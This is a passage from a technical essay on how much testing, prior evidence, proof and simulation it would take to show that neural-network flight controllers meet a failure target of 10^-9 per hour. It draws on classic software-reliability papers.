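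| Innes and Ramamoorthy | Braking car, 20 updates a second for 5 seconds | Missed detections | 5 × 10^-15 per run | Estimate, no guarantee | 200,000 runs an hour | Yes, but the probability is not credible |
| Moss and colleagues | Runway detector, single image | Approach angle and distance | 5.8 × 10^-3 per image | Estimate, no guarantee | One image in 5.8 million hours | No, and a missed image is not a crash |

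With one encounter every 1,000 hours, the bound from Katz and colleagues would allow 6 × 10^-5 near mid-air collisions per hour, about 60,000 times the target. This comparison overstates the collision rate, because the bound is for the worst possible start and most near misses are not collisions. Even if only one near miss in a hundred were a collision, the rate would still be 600 times the target.

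The 10^-6 figure from Badings and colleagues matches the per-encounter limit derived earlier for collision avoidance, but it would be 1,000 times too high for a landing under the FAA's method and 60,000 times too high for a minute of stabilisation.

### From one run to an hour

The earlier formula for repeated episodes, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also bounds the failure probability over n consecutive runs, provided that p bounds the failure probability of a run from any state in which the previous run could have ended. With the racing car's bound of 5 percent per five-second run, the combined bound exceeds one half after 14 runs, or 70 seconds. After an hour, or 720 runs, it is too close to 1 to be useful. To keep the hourly failure probability within 10^-9, each run would need a bound of about 1.4 × 10^-12.

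Even this calculation assumes too much about the racing car, because the 5 percent figure is an average over start positions in one hallway, and five seconds later the car is somewhere else. Geng and colleagues would need new data for each stretch of track.

Researchers could instead analyse the whole hour at once, but they would then have to divide the risk among many more steps. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives safety over a fixed number of steps from a condition that must hold with a given probability at each step. If the system stays safe at each step with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it survives H steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^H. At ten updates a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so a target failure probability of 10^-9 per hour requires a δ of at most about 2.8 × 10^-14.

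Skipping this division is unsafe because, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out, errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. If each of 50 steps stays within its limits in 95 percent of runs, the share of runs that stay within them at every step could be anywhere from zero to 95 percent. But dividing the risk means each step must allow for rarer and larger errors. This widens the set of states the system might reach, and the next step starts from that wider set. Geng and colleagues warn that over long periods the resulting bounds become too loose to use.

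Certificates handle long periods better. Suppose engineers rescale the danger score so that it is at least 1 in unsafe states and at most γ at the start. If the average score rises by no more than c at each step, then:

probability of failure within N steps ≤ γ + c × N

When c is zero, the bound doesn't grow. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) seeks bounds of this kind, on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Such bounds may be impossible for an aircraft in cruise. If gusts have no upper limit and never stop, one will eventually be strong enough to upset the aircraft, so c must be above zero. With 50 updates a second and half of the 10^-9 set aside for γ, c could be at most 2.8 × 10^-15.

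Encounters differ because more warning time makes them safer. In the model used by Katz and colleagues, the highest collision probability falls from 1 with no time left to about 0.06 with 40 seconds of warning. The hourly rate therefore depends on how many encounters occur in an hour, not on the ninety 40-second periods in it.

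## How much testing would show that a converted target is met?

To show with 95 percent confidence that a controller's failure probability is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure. A controller with failure probability p gets through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. When n is large enough to bring this down to 5 percent, a controller as bad as p would pass only one test in 20:

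(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of one in a thousand, the exact answer is 2,995 trials. For an hourly target T, the same reasoning gives 3/T hours.

Showing that a target of 10^-9 per hour is met takes 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years. If p is the target failure rate per hour, one failure raises the required hours from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and two failures raise them to 6.3/p.

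A controller that only just met the target would have a 5 percent chance of passing this test. For a 90 percent chance, a controller would need a true failure rate of about 3.5 × 10^-11 per hour, nearly 30 times better than the target.

Much shorter tests can easily miss failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 random episodes would have found no falls about nine times out of ten.

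### Changing the unit saves nothing

Converting the target to a smaller unit does not change the total testing time, because each trial gets shorter but the limit falls by the same factor. With r episodes per hour, the limit is T/r per episode, so the tester needs 3r/T episodes. Each lasts 1/r hours, so the total is 3/T hours for any r.

| Unit | Limit per unit | Failure-free units needed | Flight time |
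|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 10^-9 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^9 hours |
| One-minute episode | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^9 hours |
| Decision, at 50 a second | 5.6 × 10^-15 | 5.4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^9 hours |

The last row assumes that decisions are independent. If there are only ten independent samples an hour, as in the earlier six-minute example, the tester needs 3 × 10^10 samples, which still takes 3 × 10^9 hours. A faster camera would produce more images in that time but add little evidence.

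Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar conversion at NASA's Langley Research Center. To keep the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight to 10^-9, a program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than 2.78 × 10^-15 of them. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program exactly at this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

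Butler and Finelli then kept the test time per input the same and supposed that the program received inputs less often. With one input an hour, the expected test time fell to 32 years, and with one a month it fell to 16 days. The test is shorter because it skips the idle time between inputs. They point out that a flight control system can't benefit, because it needs at least about ten inputs every second.

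### What does reduce the testing

A collision avoidance system does have idle time between encounters. With one encounter every 1,000 flight hours, the limit is 10^-6 per encounter, and the system needs 3 million failure-free encounters to show that it meets this limit. That would still take 3 × 10^9 hours of ordinary flight, but a simulator can skip the idle time. At 40 seconds each, the encounters last about 33,000 hours in total, which 100 computers running in real time would finish in about two weeks.

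In exchange, the tester has to trust the encounter model for how often encounters happen and what they are like. If aircraft really met traffic every 100 hours, the limit would be 10^-7 and the test would be ten times too short. Leaving out a type of encounter could be worse. Suppose one real encounter in 10,000 involves a glider, the controller always fails with gliders, and the model includes no gliders. The controller could succeed in every simulated encounter while its real failure probability was 10^-4, a hundred times the limit. The tester also has to show that the controller does no harm between encounters, for example by diving to avoid traffic that isn't there.

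The saving is smaller for landings. Testing against the FAA's limit of 10^-9 per landing requires 3 billion landings, and simulating only the last two minutes of each would still take 100 million hours.

Relying less on the controller to meet the target also shortens the test. If a monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000, the controller can produce up to 10^-5 dangerous commands per hour and still meet the target. Showing that it stays within this limit takes 3 × 10^5 hours, which a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would complete in one year.

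This saving depends on the monitor being independent of the controller. To show that the monitor misses no more than one dangerous command in 10,000, the tester must see it catch 30,000 in a row. If the controller produces dangerous commands at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, collecting that many takes 3 × 10^9 hours, which is the testing time the monitor was supposed to save. The tester can produce dangerous commands artificially instead, but they may not resemble the ones the controller would produce in service.

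Running the controller and monitor together for a feasible time would not show that they fail independently either. Butler and Finelli consider separately written programs that each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If the programs were independent, two would fail together at a rate of about 10^-10 per hour. If they actually failed together at 10^-7 per hour, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

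### The case against testing

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that nobody could demonstrate failure rates like 10^-9 for complex software before it entered service. Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion in a paper published that year.

Both papers reject a shortcut called reliability growth modelling, in which developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs. For one program, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach 2.78 × 10^-15 failures per input, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

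Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns from testing diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only another long test would reveal. This is a particular problem for neural networks because retraining can change every parameter, so a cautious assessor might discard all the earlier test hours.

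Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer could conclude from a perfect record. If the observer knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand, the probability of surviving another t hours after t_0 hours without failure is:

R(t) = t_0 / (t_0 + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another 10^9. An even chance of surviving another 10^9 hours would require 10^9 observed hours without failure.

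Neither pair thought better statistics would solve the problem. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: relax the requirement or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini thought 10^-9 was a reasonable requirement because it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. They suggested designing systems so that no software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines took this approach by not letting anyone assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software.

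The argument against relying on testing alone still holds. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to assess machine learning in road vehicles, calls it infeasible to demonstrate safety by mileage alone. In replies to the 1993 papers, researchers mostly accept this argument and look for other evidence to add to test results.

### Adding prior evidence

The design process, earlier tests and experience with similar products may give an assessor some reason to trust a controller before new tests begin. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and update it as test results arrive. Choosing a prior that the evidence justifies is difficult.

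Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few beliefs, then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply it to a safety monitor in a car. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the failure probability is no more than ε. For very small probabilities, their result implies that reaching confidence c in a looser limit b takes this many failure-free trials:

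n ≥ ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − a) / a)] / (b − ε)

In their example, ε is 1.09 × 10^-10 per classification. The table treats each flight hour as a trial and uses the same ε to show a rate of 10^-9 per hour with 95 percent confidence.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1.09 × 10^-10 | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.3 × 10^9 |
| 90 percent | 8.4 × 10^8 |
| 94 percent | 2.2 × 10^8 |
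| 95 percent | None |

An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the controller is nine times better than the target still needs 840 million hours of testing, a reduction of less than a factor of four. An assessor who is 95 percent sure needs no testing, because that is already the required confidence. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued in 1993 that a feasible test adds little to a belief about such low failure rates.

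A less cautious prior can greatly reduce the amount of testing that seems necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free demands would give a 99 percent probability that the next 46 also succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 are needed. When they kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges, with boundaries at 10^-6 and 10^-4, and assumed the worst case within each range, the number rose to 46,861. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a uniform prior may be dangerously optimistic because it adds unjustified assumptions.

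These calculations also assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

The detail in the test records matters too. A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening without one, and some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that using such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In one case, after a single failure, an assessor with the less detailed log could regain confidence after enough successes, but an assessor who knew the type of failure never could. The second assessor had no evidence against the possibility that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. Given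 evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes both kinds of error, that assessor could regain confidence after a finite number of further successes.

### The possibility that there are no faults

A more promising kind of prior evidence concerns the chance that software has no dangerous faults at all. If it has none, it will never cause a dangerous failure, however long the fleet flies. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine this chance with a record of failure-free operation. If P is the prior probability that the software is fault-free, and q is the failure probability per demand if it isn't, then:

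probability of no future failure = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

Nobody knows q, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest probability of operating without failure. If P is 0.9 and a fleet has flown for a year without a failure, the probability of another failure-free year is more than 95 percent. The table gives the worst-case probabilities for longer periods.

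| Length of future operation | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as past operation | 83 percent | 97 percent |
| Ten times as long | 60 percent | 93 percent |
| Unlimited | 50 percent | 90 percent |

Strigini and Povyakalo argue that a 90 percent chance of having no catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy the requirement that catastrophic failures are not anticipated in the life of the fleet. They accept that this would not be enough for the public if the remaining 10 percent included the possibility of software that crashed on one flight in a hundred. Some evidence from operation would have to rule that out, but it would not have to show a failure rate as low as 10^-9.

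Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the same mathematics to explain how certification might work in practice. A successful aircraft type may make between 10^8 and 10^9 flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. They suggest that the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger, and so on.

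Suppose P is 0.9 and, after 1,000 test flights, five aircraft each make two flights a day for six months, or about 1,800 flights in total. The formula gives at least a 96 percent chance that they all pass without a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe could be as high as 4 percent, whereas a target of 10^-9 per hour would allow about seven in a million for four-hour flights. The true risk may be far below 4 percent, but the method doesn't show that these early flights meet the hourly target, so their passengers may face more risk than it allows.

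Experience is also weaker evidence when the operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor wants to show that an autonomous vehicle's failure probability is below 10^-3 in a new setting. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, the assessor's confidence was 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised it to 89.9 percent, and more of them would hardly have helped. An airline that moved a landing controller from dry airports to snowy ones would face the same limit.

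A 90 percent chance of having no dangerous faults is hard to justify for a neural network. Strigini and Povyakalo would base that figure on a process that had repeatedly produced fault-free products, or on checks known to catch nearly all faults. No neural controller has such a record in civil aviation, and developers usually release networks they know are wrong on some inputs. A network could still count as fault-free if none of its errors could lead to a catastrophe, but someone would have to show that for the whole closed loop.

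### Proving part of the behaviour

A proof that covers only some conditions can still reduce the amount of testing. Suppose engineers prove the controller safe except in conditions that make up a share u of flight time. The failure rate in those conditions can then be as high as T/u, so the tester needs only 3u/T hours of failure-free operation in them. If u is one in a thousand, the requirement falls from 3 billion hours to 3 million.

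The saving depends on the proof's assumptions being true. Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. For example, a proof might assume that gusts never exceed the aircraft's design limit. Regulators accept a probability of 10^-5 per flight hour for gusts at that limit, so failures in stronger gusts could occur up to 10,000 times as often as the target allows. The engineers would need other evidence for those gusts, such as 30,000 successful simulated encounters.

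The proof itself could also contain a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the tools for formal proof had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor has little basis for quantifying the risk.

### Simulated hours and simulator error

Littlewood and Strigini also acknowledged in 2011 that faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors, it can complete 3 × 10^9 flight hours in about four months. A simulator that must produce realistic camera images may be much slower, and if it ran at real-time speed, the same processors would need about 340 years.

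But these hours count as evidence about the aircraft only if the simulator is accurate:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + simulator error

The simulator error is the rate of failures that would happen in reality but not in the simulator. Suppose that once in a million flight hours, ice forms on the camera lens in a pattern that the simulator can't reproduce, and the controller crashes. The simulator error is then at least 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times the target. A longer simulation would give a better estimate of the simulated failure rate but leave this error unchanged.

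Measuring the error takes real flights, and the 3/p rule applies to them too. If the usual 100 or so real landings all matched an automatic landing simulation, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 3 percent of landings differ from it. Engineers can infer more for a conventional autopilot if its behaviour changes smoothly with wind and weight, because agreement at a few points is then evidence of agreement at the points in between. This inference is much weaker for a network, because it can respond very differently to two similar images.

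Littlewood and Strigini add that the software around the simulation may be wrong, including the test oracle, which decides whether each run succeeded. A monitor is especially difficult to judge because, if it takes control and the aircraft lands safely, the flight record doesn't show whether the aircraft would have crashed otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe using simulation to reconstruct what would have happened, but note that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive. They also cite Zhao and others, who argue that scenario-based testing needs a stronger statistical basis, including for claims about how faithful a simulation is.

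Importance sampling tests likely failure cases more often, then corrects the estimate for that oversampling. Uesato and colleagues used it to estimate failure rates with far fewer simulated episodes, but it does not correct for simulator error. Temporal-logic margins measure how close each run came to breaking a precisely stated rule, such as "stay within 10 metres of the centreline until stopped". They give more information than a pass or fail, but using near misses to predict failure rates of 10^-9 requires an assumption about how quickly larger deviations become rare.

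### Why more images may not help

Testing a perception network on real images avoids the errors in simulated ones, but the 3/p rule requires a random sample of what the network will see. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most image collections are closer to quota samples, in which the collectors choose categories and fill each with whatever images they can find. Such a sample is reliable only if the collectors choose nearly at random within each category and know how common each category is. A collection could contain the right share of rainy approaches and still be misleading if most of its images came from two airports.

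Researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using the original collection methods. Networks trained on the original collections did much worse on the new images. If the failure rate changes noticeably between two test sets collected in the same way, neither set can support a claim about one failure in a billion.

Goldman and Tsotsos also ask whether a billion images could represent a population of 10^20, but this objection is weaker because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on the share of the population it covers. Three billion randomly chosen landings without a failure would be enough to show a failure rate below 10^-9 per landing, however many different images a camera could produce. But an airline that recorded a million landings a year would need 3,000 years to collect that many.
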